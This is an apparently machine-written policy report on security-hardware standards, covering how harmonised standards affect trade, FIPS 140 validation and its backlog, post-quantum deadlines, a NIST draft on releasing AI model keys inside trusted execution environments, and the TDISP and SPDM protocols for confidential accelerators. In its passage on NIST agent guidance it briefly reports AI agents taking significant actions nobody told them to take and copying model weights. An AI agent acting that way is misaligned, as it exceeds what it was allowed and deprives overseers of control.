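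extra profit in that country > cost of complying there

If two countries share a standard, the company pays once and the condition becomes

extra profit at home + extra profit abroad > cost of complying once

Suppose that complying with a standard costs a company $10 million and brings in an extra $6 million in each country that uses it. If two countries had separate standards, the company would lose $4 million on each, so it would ignore both. Complying with a shared standard would earn it $2 million. The model also allows buyers' preferences to differ, so a shared standard can lose some of its advantage if customers in one country prefer their national standard.

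To measure the effect, Schmidt and Steingress matched standards to trade in about 1,250 product categories among 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. They counted a harmonisation event when the importing country's standards body released a standard that the exporting country's body had released earlier or in the same year. They compared trade in products with and without such events, controlling for changes that affected all of a country's exports or imports of a product, or all trade between two countries. A harmonisation event raised trade in the product by 0.59% on average. The estimate fell to 0.36%, and became less certain, when they also controlled for tariffs.

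These effects are small, but harmonisation is common. In a typical year it affected about 42% of the trade flows in the data. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that it added 0.30 percentage points a year to trade growth, or about 5% of the total. Estimating the effect separately for each product category raised the estimate to 0.77 points, or 13%. Tariff cuts contributed only 0.06 points over the same period.

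The gains went mainly to large companies. In French customs data, exporters in the top quarter by sales increased their exports by 1.1% after a harmonisation event, while smaller exporters' sales abroad did not change significantly. Harmonisation also did not bring a significant number of new companies into exporting. This fits the model, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales.

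These estimates do not show what happens when a country adopts a standard of its own, as China did. Schmidt and Steingress also review studies that are more relevant to China's case because they separate countries that share a standard from those that don't. Chen and Mattoo (2008) studied agreements among European countries to harmonise their rules or recognise each other's. Trade among the participants grew, but exports from excluded countries could fall. Reyes (2011) found a better result for outsiders in electronics, where more US companies exported to the European Union after it harmonised its standards. Outside companies gain from building one design for Europe instead of many, but may still lose market share to European companies that gain more. Other studies in the review found that restrictive regulations reduced companies' exports and discouraged them from entering a market, with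 less effect on large companies. In 2003, WAPI resembled these regulations more than a voluntary standard.

### Why security hardware may be different

The trade estimates come mostly from ordinary goods and friendly countries. Trade within Europe accounts for more than 62% of the estimated gain, and trade among emerging economies for 1%. A buyer of screws made to a common standard can measure them and has little reason to care which government the manufacturer answers to. A buyer of security hardware has more reason to care, because a product can pass every functional test and still contain a hidden weakness that a government might have forced the supplier to add. A shared standard reduces the cost of entering the market but does not remove this suspicion.

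ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) reports that the surveillance camera maker Hikvision was among the first companies to win the top rating in a Chinese security certification for consumer cameras, under standards it had helped write. Sanctions continued to restrict its sales abroad. The certificate may help Hikvision with Chinese buyers, but it gives foreign governments little reassurance about the Chinese state's influence over the company. China is also suspicious of US suppliers. In August 2026 it put the security company Palo Alto Networks under review, according to China Daily's *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (2026).

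A common standard for security hardware therefore probably increases trade between rival states by less than the average estimate suggests. It can still help if it lets outsiders examine the design. WAPI's secret cipher prevented this, but China later allowed it by publishing its algorithms for TPM 2.0. Even so, outsiders cannot tell from a published design whether a particular chip matches it, and no standard can open a market that the supplier's own government has closed, as the US has done with export rules for some AI chips.

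## NIST: mandatory validation of cryptography and draft guidance on confidential AI

The United States has a rule for encryption that binds federal agencies as buyers but leaves most private buyers free. It is narrower than China's WAPI mandate, which would have applied to everyone who sold wireless equipment in China. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard behind the US rule, Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140, and runs a testing programme for it with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. In May 2026 NIST also published a draft report on confidential computing for AI, but following it is voluntary and products cannot be tested against it.

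### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 applies to cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, software or firmware, inside a defined boundary, that encrypts data, signs it or stores keys. It can be a whole product, such as a smart card, or a component, such as the encryption library in a web server. According to 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a certificate attests that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, can erase its keys, and tests itself when it starts. From level 2 upwards, it also attests that the hardware resists or reacts to physical tampering.

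The standard has four levels. Software alone can meet level 1. At level 2, tampering has to leave visible evidence, such as a broken seal. A level 3 module also has to erase its secret keys if someone opens its cover, and a level 4 module has to stay secure at abnormal temperatures and voltages. A company may need different levels for different products. NIST's *Modules In Process List*, which is public and covers products under review, shows that Apple has applied for level 1 for its encryption software and level 2, with level 3 physical protection, for the key store in its processors.

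The certificate's level matters for a rented AI server because the machine's owner may be the attacker, and level 1 gives no assurance against someone who can open the case.

Certification can also provide assurance that another standard does not require. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) standard sets no particular level of assurance, but STMicroelectronics has submitted one of its TPMs for FIPS 140 testing, which would give buyers some independent evidence of the module's strength.

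A certificate covers one version of a module in the configuration the laboratory tested. It does not cover the product around the module or the people who manage the keys. Certified modules have had serious flaws. Examples in 808bits include ROCA, a weakness in how some chips generated keys, and a certified YubiKey login device that was weaker than the consumer model because of the self-tests FIPS required.

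Some buyers don't use the certified configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who bought one company's certified key-storage machines ran them with FIPS mode off. This account is second-hand and concerns a single vendor, but many early TPMs also went unused.

### How a manufacturer gets a certificate

The manufacturer hires an accredited independent laboratory, which tests the module against published test requirements and sends the results to the government programme with a signed recommendation. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, officials quickly check the submission and return any comments to the laboratory. They then queue the module for a full review, which can lead to more comments and testing. When both sides have settled every comment, the programme assigns a certificate number and publishes it. The government review is a useful check because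 the manufacturer hires the laboratory that tests its product.

The 2020 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page treats data encrypted by a module without a validation certificate as unprotected plaintext. An agency that has to encrypt its data therefore can't meet that obligation with an unvalidated product, however well designed. When the General Services Administration asked suppliers about new encryption products, it repeated that agencies must use validated modules whenever cryptography protects federal information, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues RFI on Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness*.

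NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that a supplier does not always need its own certificate, because it can build another vendor's validated module into its product. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the module performs all the product's cryptography, and then to check the letter against the public entry. Using another vendor's module helps small companies, which can buy a certified component instead of paying for the test. It helps less for a chip maker whose encryption engine is part of its own processor.

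### The switch to FIPS 140-3

In 2019, NIST replaced FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001, with FIPS 140-3. The new version takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, which was itself based on FIPS 140-2. According to Encryption Consulting, the two main changes are updated requirements for software and firmware and, at the higher security levels, tests for non-invasive attacks. These include attacks through the side channels that confidential computing leaves open.

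The international basis should make it easier to design one module for several countries. A manufacturer selling to US agencies still has to pass the North American test, because those agencies need a certificate from the joint programme. Foreign companies can apply for a certificate directly, whereas China's 2003 rule required them to seek a licence from their Chinese competitors. At the end of November 2026, the programme's queue included modules from Samsung, Thales and Alibaba.

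It also included one from Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker under Western sanctions. NIST says that FIPS 140 has no requirements about a module's supply chain or its supplier's ownership, and leaves buyers to consider both. This keeps the test technical, but a certificate therefore cannot settle suspicions about a supplier's government.

The programme began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020. On 21 September 2026 it moved all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its "historical" list. Historical status differs from revocation, after which a supplier can no longer use the certificate to show compliance. NIST says agencies should not put historical modules in new systems, but may still buy them for existing ones and decide for themselves whether the risk of continued use is acceptable.

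The date therefore did not force agencies to switch anything off, but it reduced the new business open to suppliers that had only old certificates. It could also affect companies that had done their own testing in time, because a module that relies on functions in another vendor's module becomes historical when the other module does.

### The queue and new hardware

In early 2026, David Hawes, who manages the programme at NIST, said its backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reports that the last 30 validations took 348 days on average. The NIST laboratory that houses the programme had lost about 89 employees in a year and had 289 left. Hawes said the backlog would have been shorter without the recent staff losses.

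NIST had tried several ways to speed up validation. In 2024 it issued interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and were valid for two years instead of five. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) judged that this had not shortened the process much. He reported a new plan to review some simpler modules less exhaustively, which aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. NIST also wants to automate much of the work and eventually cut validation to days.

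On 30 November 2026 NIST's list still contained 181 modules, down from 201 in early September, according to the daily count in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. The total includes modules that reviewers are already examining, so the queue for review is shorter. NIST named 172 of the 181, and only 13 of those were waiting for a review to start. Nine of the 13 had reached that stage since 28 October. The other four were SK hynix storage drives, one of which had been waiting since August 2025. NIST does not explain why, and a module can also be held up because its laboratory has not paid the fee. Most applicants now probably spend more time on testing and reviewers' comments than on waiting for a reviewer.

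ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that testing can also cost more than $200,000 in fees, laboratory work and consultants, and that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months. The time estimate may now be too high because ABI assumed a queue of nearly two years. The cost is small for NVIDIA or Intel but could be serious for a start-up with one chip.

A year's delay matters more for AI chips than for smart cards. A company that releases a new accelerator every year may already be selling the next one when the certificate arrives. A federal buyer then has to wait for the new part to be certified or buy the older one. Updates create a similar problem. The certificate applies to a particular version, so a firmware fix can leave an agency running code that the laboratory never tested.

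Intel had four hardware encryption modules in the queue at the end of November. All four had been back with the laboratory for comments since late May or early June. NVIDIA and AMD had none among the named entries, but they may already hold certificates or have modules among the nine entries that NIST did not name.

### Post-quantum algorithms

The move to post-quantum cryptography will put many more modules through the programme. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that most systems use to exchange keys and sign data. NIST published three replacements in August 2024. ML-KEM (FIPS 203) lets two parties establish a shared secret key, and ML-DSA (FIPS 204) and SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) produce digital signatures.

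A June 2026 executive order gave agencies until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST plans to deprecate the older public-key methods after 2030 and prohibit them after 2035. Between those dates, agencies can use them only if they accept the risk.

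Few certified products support post-quantum cryptography. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen were for software and six for hardware security modules, dedicated machines that store keys. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released both algorithms in April 2025 and got its certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026. Agencies whose products include OpenSSL may have to wait longer, because the manufacturer still has to adopt and test the certified version. They can therefore face a deadline to adopt the new algorithms while being barred from using products that already include them but are not yet certified.

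On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, for some structured lattice problems. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on this type of mathematics. A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the sizes the standards use, the attack would need more computing power than known attacks, but warned that improvements could change this assessment.

NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the agency also promised to retire the older, quantum-vulnerable methods sooner, but gave no new dates. The attack does not affect SLH-DSA, which does not depend on lattices.

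Confidential computing is only partly exposed to quantum attacks. Memory encryption uses symmetric ciphers, and NIST considers the ones it has approved adequate if they offer at least 128 bits of security. The public-key algorithms that sign attestation evidence and protect a model's key in transit are more vulnerable. Manufacturers that fix these algorithms in silicon may be unable to replace them after the sale.

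### The draft on confidential AI

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) describes how to run an AI model on a rented server without exposing the model or its data to the cloud provider. NIST published the report, NIST IR 8320E, as an initial public draft on 29 May 2026, with comments open until 13 July. Bartock works at NIST, Souppaya worked there when he contributed to the report, and Knoll works for Intel.

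The draft has four stages, numbered from zero:

- **Stage 0:** The user rents a virtual machine with a trusted execution environment (TEE).
- **Stage 1:** The user sets up remote attestation.
- **Stage 2:** The relying party sets a policy for releasing the key, which may require a particular version of the code, for example.
- **Stage 3:** The machine passes attestation, receives the key and runs the model.

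The appendices give commands for building a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data, using a Microsoft Azure virtual machine with TDX, Intel's TEE technology. The key release follows much the same steps as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The verifier, a service called Intel Trust Authority, gives the program in the TEE a token if the hardware's evidence is sound. The program passes the token to Intel's Key Broker Service, which compares it with reference values and, if they match, requests the model's key from a separate key management system.

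In that last step, the key management system checks its own policy before it gives the broker the key, so a mistake in the broker's policy won't necessarily release the model. Having two checks helps only if different people control them, because an intruder with access to both could change both policies.

The prototype is a demonstration, and its creators took shortcuts to keep it simple. It stores passwords in an unencrypted file, which they advise against in a secure system, and does not check the key broker's network certificate. The sample settings also put the broker on the same virtual machine as the program that requests keys from it. A developer protecting valuable model weights would have to change all of this.

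The model's key is also protected in transit by RSA, which NIST plans to deprecate after 2030. Someone who recorded the exchange and copied the encrypted model might be able to decrypt both with a future quantum computer, unless the network connection had its own post-quantum protection.

A larger limitation for AI is that the prototype protects a model running on a CPU and does not show how to extend attestation and memory encryption to a GPU. It is useful for learning how key release works, but much less useful for building a service with a large model.

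Intel supplies the TEE, the verifier and the key broker, so a customer who copied the prototype would depend on one company both to build the hardware and to judge its evidence. The draft describes the prototype as "only one possible way to solve the security challenges" and says it is not meant to exclude other products. NIST also says that it does not endorse the products it names. Intel still gains a worked example of its technology in a government publication, which engineers may copy because it includes the commands. That is a much smaller advantage than Chinese companies had under WAPI. NIST also asked holders of essential patents to license them for free or on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms.

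### Why nobody can be certified against the draft

The report by Bartock and colleagues was still an initial public draft in early December 2026. An earlier draft in the same series, NIST's *Hardware Enabled Security* (2023), also covered confidential computing but focused on protecting machine identities, such as cryptographic keys.

Finalising NIST's confidential-computing draft would not by itself make certification possible. To certify a product, a laboratory needs requirements that the product can fail and a test for each one. FIPS 140-3 has both, along with a programme that accepts the results. The draft describes an architecture and its benefits, but does not specify how short-lived a token must be, which attacks a trusted execution environment must resist or how a verifier must handle an outdated chip. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow it while offering very different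 protection.

Parts of such a system can still be certified. A federal agency that relied on the prototype's encryption to protect its data would need validated modules for that encryption. But a laboratory could approve the module that encrypts the key without examining the policy for releasing the key. The module would therefore still qualify for its certificate even if the broker exposed the model by releasing the key to any machine that requested it.

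### NIST's controls for AI systems and agents

NIST is also adapting its general security rules to AI. Its catalogue for federal systems, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of controls, such as limiting users' access or encrypting stored data. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular use. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST changed the project's title in October 2026 because an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

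NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive-AI overlay in January. Its proposed controls include encrypting stored data, isolating processes from each other, checking the integrity of software and firmware, and confirming that components are authentic. None specifically requires confidential computing or remote attestation. An ordinary operating system can isolate processes by giving each one its own memory, but this does not protect the processes from the operator. SP 800-53 has an optional enhancement for separating processes in hardware, but the outline does not include it.

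The omission is not final, because NIST described the list as incomplete and asked for suggestions. Predictive AI is also a weak test of NIST's intentions, since the examples are software for forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. Rules on valuable model weights would fit better in the overlay for AI developers. NIST planned to release the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. In early December the project page still listed no full draft.

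NIST's recent advice on agents also concentrates on software and procedures. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes measures such as minimal access rights, single-use infrastructure and monitored network gateways. The agencies identified copying model weights as a particular concern, but the measures the article describes do not include a TEE.

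Later that month, NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published ten principles for agent identity. Under the principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, temporary permissions and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Hardware could help protect that identity and record, but the principles as reported do not require it.

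Voluntary NIST documents can still influence buyers. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who accuse a company of poor security. Private standards can also adopt NIST's texts. For example, the draft SL5 standard for protecting model weights adopts FIPS 140-3 and SP 800-53. Neither kind of influence would do much to increase the adoption of confidential computing until NIST or someone else turned NIST's general advice into requirements that a buyer could check.

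## TDISP and SPDM: specifications that connect AI accelerators to protected memory

NIST's prototype runs its model on a CPU, but large language models need accelerators. Extending a trusted execution environment (TEE) to an accelerator is partly a standards problem, because the processor and the accelerator often come from different companies. Two industry consortia have written specifications to make them work together. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), the specification that gives an accelerator access to protected memory, dates from 2022. Linux was still adding support for it in 2026, when NVIDIA was already selling confidential GPUs that used its own method.

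### Why processors kept devices out

AMD's (2023) white paper on its server processors describes how its confidential virtual machines divide their memory into private and shared parts. The processor encrypts the private part and lets only the virtual machine write to it. The shared part is open to the host, the server software that the cloud company controls. The processor treated every device as an extension of the host, so a GPU could reach only shared memory. This was sensible because a dishonest operator could reprogram a device, or plug in a hostile one, to copy any memory it could reach.

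To send data to a device, the virtual machine had to copy it into a shared "bounce buffer", which the host could also read. This hardly matters for a disk, because the virtual machine can encrypt a file before storing it and the disk never needs the key. But a GPU has to compute on the unencrypted data, so it has to hold a key and take part in the encryption.

Software in the TEE agrees on a key with NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, then encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory, and results return by the same route. This design has the advantage of working with processors that have no special support for confidential devices, but the CPU has to encrypt everything it sends and copy it one extra time. The method also depends on NVIDIA's own software, so a rival accelerator maker would have to develop an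 equivalent.

### From certificate to memory access

The standard solution combines three specifications. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) comes from DMTF, a consortium that writes standards for managing computers. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) and TDISP come from PCI-SIG, the consortium behind PCI Express (PCIe), which connects a processor to the devices in a server.

A security manager on the processor's side runs the exchange. It is firmware or software that the host cannot alter. The device has a security manager too. AMD describes the sequence as follows:

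1. **Identify the device.** The processor's security manager uses SPDM to obtain the device's certificates, which lead back to its manufacturer. The two managers then agree on session keys. The host carries their messages back and forth but cannot read them.
2. **Encrypt the connection.** Over the SPDM session, the managers agree on a separate set of keys for IDE. From then on, the hardware at each end encrypts the data packets and detects any changes to them.
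3. **Lock the device.** The host assigns an interface, a share of the device, to a customer's virtual machine. The device then freezes all the interface's settings that affect security.
4. **Inspect it.** The virtual machine checks the certificates and the device's measurements, which can reveal outdated firmware, for example. It also checks where the host has placed the device's controls in memory, because the host could have substituted those of a different device.
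5. **Grant access.** If the virtual machine accepts the device, the interface starts to run and can read and write private memory directly. The processor checks each access against a table that the host cannot edit.

TDISP tracks the last three steps with four states. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, gives their formal names as CONFIG_UNLOCKED, CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN and ERROR.

| State | What it means | What happens next |
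|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can change any setting. The interface can serve ordinary virtual machines but cannot reach private memory. | The host asks for a lock. |
| Locked | The security settings are frozen. The interface cannot transfer data while the virtual machine inspects it. | The virtual machine accepts it, and it starts to run. |
| Run | The settings stay frozen. The interface can reach the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it. | The host unlocks it when the virtual machine has finished. |
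| Error | The device has detected a change or fault that endangers the data. | The host returns it to the unlocked state. |

The device must erase the customer's data before it returns to the unlocked state, so the next customer cannot recover it.

The device interface has to be locked before it is inspected. Otherwise the host could present a correctly configured device, wait for approval and then change the settings. During planning for Linux support in November 2023, the AMD engineer Kardashevskiy outlined a single command that took an interface through both the locked and running states. Another developer replied that the interface should stay locked until the virtual machine had approved the device.

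IDE deals with some of the basic physical attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium counts as in scope. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, explains that PCI-SIG designed IDE against attackers with bus analysers, malicious switches or "interposer" cards that sit between a device and its slot. Solomon, whose employer Synopsys sells PCIe designs to chip makers, writes that before cloud computing, companies ran their own data centres and considered such attacks extremely unlikely. With IDE, an attacker who controls a switch on the route can copy the encrypted packets but not decrypt them.

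All this makes the customer more dependent on the device's manufacturer. The device's security manager has to enforce the lock, keep the keys secret and report measurements accurately. Solomon warns that building a secure environment for it may be new to many chip designers. A flaw there could expose the private memory the virtual machine has opened to the device. The host can also remove the device at any time.

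### Who was ready when TDISP came out

Each processor maker needs a feature that supports TDISP. AMD's is SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), Intel's is TDX Connect, and Arm provides support through its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). AMD says it worked with PCI-SIG and other companies for several years to develop TDISP, and it published the SEV-TIO white paper in March 2023. Intel's TDX Connect architecture is dated the same month (Intel, 2023). AMD and Intel, the largest makers of server processors, therefore described their TDISP features within about a year of the specification's release.

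PCI-SIG made IDE and TDISP optional, so an accelerator can conform to PCIe without either. The pressure to include them comes from processor makers. According to Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*, a device needs SPDM, IDE and TDISP to work with TDX Connect. The utility tests whether a device's implementations of these protocols work with Intel's. Unlike FIPS 140 testing, it does not give a buyer independent evidence that the device resists attack.

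AMD expects a common interface to speed up adoption, because a processor that supports TDISP can work with any device that also supports it. A common interface should matter most to smaller accelerator makers, which lack NVIDIA's resources to develop and maintain a separate method for each processor.

### Four years from specification to cloud service

The specifications moved into products slowly:

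- **Late 2021:** PCI-SIG released IDE, by Solomon's dating.
- **2022:** PCI-SIG published TDISP after almost two years of work.
- **March 2023:** AMD and Intel described their matching processor features.
- **January 2024:** Williams, a Linux developer, asked for comments on code for device authentication, a first step towards TDISP.
- **October 2024:** AMD launched its fifth-generation EPYC server processors, which Google later chose for its confidential accelerator.
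- **December 2025:** Linux developers accepted the first part of the code, for version 6.19.
- **February 2026:** AMD proposed code that lets a virtual machine lock and accept a device.
- **November 2026:** Google and AMD announced TPU 8tx, a confidential accelerator system that probably uses TDISP.

After TDISP came out, it took about three years for Linux to include even the link encryption that TDISP relies on. Google took about four years to announce a cloud accelerator that seems to use the whole protocol, and was not yet selling it at the time.

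Linux support took so long partly because the processor makers had built their security managers differently. AMD's runs on a coprocessor inside the chip, while Intel's and Arm's are software in a protected mode of the main processor. Linux developers wanted common code for all of them, but in November 2023 Kardashevskiy wrote that he had spent hours trying to generalise the design without success. Two years later, Williams (2025) reported in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* that several vendors had agreed on the core and had three implementations, though he submitted only AMD's at that point.

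That first part establishes an encrypted link but does not let a device into private memory. Kardashevskiy's *PCI/TSM* patches (2026) list the full plan in four phases:

1. encryption of the PCIe link
2. locking and accepting a device
3. secure access to memory and device controls
4. attestation of the device, with its certificates and measurements

Because attestation comes last, a virtual machine could accept a locked device in the second phase, before Linux provides the certificates and measurements needed to judge the device properly. A customer told that Linux "supports TDISP" should therefore ask which phases are complete.

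Intel was behind AMD. Xu's *PCI/TSM* patches (2026), posted in March, added only link encryption for TDX Connect. They were intended for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive", and appear to have missed it, since a reviewer was still commenting on them in July, when developers were already working on version 7.2. Arm was further behind. A change to the Linux kernel's *drivers/virt/coco* code (2026), written in May, notes that Arm's CCA implementation was not yet in the main source tree.

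These dates matter less to the largest cloud companies, which can maintain their own versions of Linux. AMD also published its unfinished code for others to use. A smaller provider that relies on a standard Linux distribution has to wait much longer.

### NVIDIA did not wait

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that NVIDIA Hopper GPUs were generally available in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that lets several organisations pool data without showing it to each other. Google also began a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's newer RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, in every region where it offers the non-confidential version. Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles some of its users' AI requests, to Google servers that use Intel TDX processors and Blackwell GPUs.

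The H100 uses the older shared buffer rather than TDISP, so TDISP cannot have created the demand for the Hopper service. Customers and cloud companies wanted the protection before the standard was ready, and NVIDIA was able to supply it alone. This early start also gives NVIDIA an advantage over accelerator makers that need TDISP to offer similar protection.

The case for TDISP would be stronger if the shared buffer made AI models much slower. The slowdown depends on what crosses the connection. A model with 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 397 gigabytes, but it normally crosses to the GPUs only once, when it loads. A prompt of 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, takes up only tens of kilobytes, so encrypting it takes little time. But the CPU also has to send the GPU a stream of instructions, and securing each one adds a small delay, which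 matters most when each instruction involves little work for the GPU.

NVIDIA measured the effect on HGX B300, a server platform with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. It ran Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, in an Intel TDX virtual machine, with confidential computing first off and then on. The tests used between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests, each with an answer of 1,024 tokens:

| Prompt length | Smallest loss of throughput | Largest loss | Average of seven tests |
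|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. The average across all 14 tests was about 96%, so 98% is closer to the best case than to what a customer should expect. Even the worst result is a modest slowdown in exchange for keeping prompts and weights from the operator.

These figures come from NVIDIA, the seller, and cover one model on one platform. NVIDIA included two specific changes to the serving software, SGLang and FlashInfer, so a customer using the standard release might lose more performance. The baseline was also a virtual machine, so the figures exclude any performance lost by moving from a bare server to a virtual one. NVIDIA lists the time before the first token appears among its measurements but omits it from its results table, although chatbot users notice that delay more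 than a small drop in throughput.

NVIDIA does not say whether the test used TDISP. It probably did not, because the host ran Linux 6.17, two versions before Linux gained its first link-encryption code, and Intel's code came later still. NVIDIA describes encrypted transfers as slower than ordinary ones and mentions extra work to stop copies from holding up the processor, which is consistent with copying data through a shared buffer. If the test did not use TDISP, direct memory access could recover only a few per cent of performance for this kind of work. It might help much more with programs that constantly move data between the CPU and the GPU. AMD claims only that avoiding the extra copy "has the potential" to improve performance, and gives no measurements. For companies that mainly run language models, the stronger reason to adopt TDISP is probably a wider choice of hardware.

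### Google's TPU 8tx

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the first major test of that argument outside NVIDIA's products. On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a version of its eighth-generation accelerator for confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* says the chip is intended for governments and regulated companies that run valuable models alongside sensitive data. Google listed the chip as "coming soon".

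The system uses the same accelerator chip as TPU 8t, Google's model for large-scale training. The main security change is in the host. In April, Google announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both of its new TPUs ran for the first time on its own Arm-based processor, Axion, and said this let it optimise the whole system. Less than seven months later, it chose AMD's fifth-generation EPYC for the confidential version.

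AMD says its processor verifies an accelerator's identity and security configuration before granting it direct access to protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit between the host and the accelerators. AMD promises "hardware isolation" while the accelerators compute, but does not mention encrypting the accelerators' own memory. It is therefore unclear how well the system would resist someone who could probe that memory directly.

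Neither company has said publicly that TPU 8tx uses TDISP, and neither AMD's announcement nor Google's product page mentions TDISP or SEV-TIO. But AMD describes a process that closely matches TDISP, in which a device's identity and configuration are checked before it gets access to private memory. According to the 2023 white paper, AMD's earlier technology gave devices no access to private memory, and SEV-TIO added it for devices that support TDISP. Google therefore likely used the standard, although the two companies could have agreed on a private variant.

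If Google did use TDISP, the existing TPU chip must already have contained most of what the specification requires, because TPU 8tx did not need a new chip. The previous generation, Ironwood, had a built-in root of trust (Google, 2025). Ordinary TPUs may therefore have included TDISP support before any customer could use it.

Google has not directly explained why it chose AMD's Epyc processors over its own Axion chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) suggests that Google's established security checks cover only AMD and Intel processors. It notes that every machine on Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines uses one or the other. AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Using Axion would have meant qualifying new hardware for a product that customers buy for its security.

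This explanation is plausible, and the Linux record supports it. Linux accepted AMD's implementation first and still lacked Arm's in May 2026. That could have made AMD the quickest choice even if Google considered Axion equally secure. A separate report by the hardware site ServeTheHome, which TechRadar cites, explains only why Google picked this generation of EPYC over the next one. The older processor already matches the speed of the TPU's PCIe connection, and it fits Google's schedule for qualifying hardware in 2027.

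Demand seems to have come from customers. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) reports that Google said outside organisations increasingly told it what they needed, including specialised encryption. Google also plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, and Oracle has said it will offer TPUs in its cloud. Google or a model developer would then have less control over who could open the server, which makes encrypting the connections more valuable.

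AMD has made the clearest commercial gain so far, a place in a product line that Google had just moved to its own processors, although TPU 8tx is only one of four systems in the generation. Google gained a product to compete with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, but its performance is hard to compare. TechRadar reports that Google claims a "near-zero" performance penalty, while Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that Google had published no specifications, prices or shipping dates for the system.

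### What stays proprietary

TDISP and IDE protect the connection between a host and a device. A large model usually runs on several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over faster links that do not use PCIe. Those results can reveal information about prompts, so an unprotected link could expose much of the data that TDISP and IDE are meant to protect.

Manufacturers protect the links between accelerators in their own ways. NVIDIA encrypts NVLink, its connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and B300 platforms. A developer whose model needs more than eight would have to find out separately how data is protected between groups of GPUs. Google connects the accelerators in TPU 8tx with its own network layout, Boardfly. AMD says that data stays encrypted as it moves between the host and the accelerators, but neither Google nor AMD names the protocol. A buyer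 can therefore check the host connection against a public specification, but has only the vendor's description of the links between accelerators.

The processor's security manager is proprietary too. Williams reports that only one of the processor architectures publishes a way for an operating system to set the encryption keys in the processor's PCIe port. On the others, Linux has to rely on the manufacturer's firmware or software to set them. This is partly deliberate for confidential computing, since a customer has no reason to accept keys that the cloud company's own software installed. It also prevents anyone from replacing a manufacturer's security manager with an independent one.

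The CXL Consortium is extending the approach to memory. Its Compute Express Link (CXL) specification lets processors use memory on attached devices. The consortium added a security protocol for TEEs in version 3.1, and its *Compliance Chapter Updates for TSP ECN* (2024) added basic compatibility tests for the protocol.

Device measurements also vary. SPDM defines part of their format and leaves the rest to the manufacturer, and under TDISP each customer decides which certificates and firmware versions to accept. Two accelerators can therefore follow the same protocol exactly and still require separate reference values. NVIDIA's customers can use the company's own service to check their devices' measurements. A cloud company can now change processors with less new engineering, but its customers still need the accelerator's maker to tell them which measurements a good device should report.

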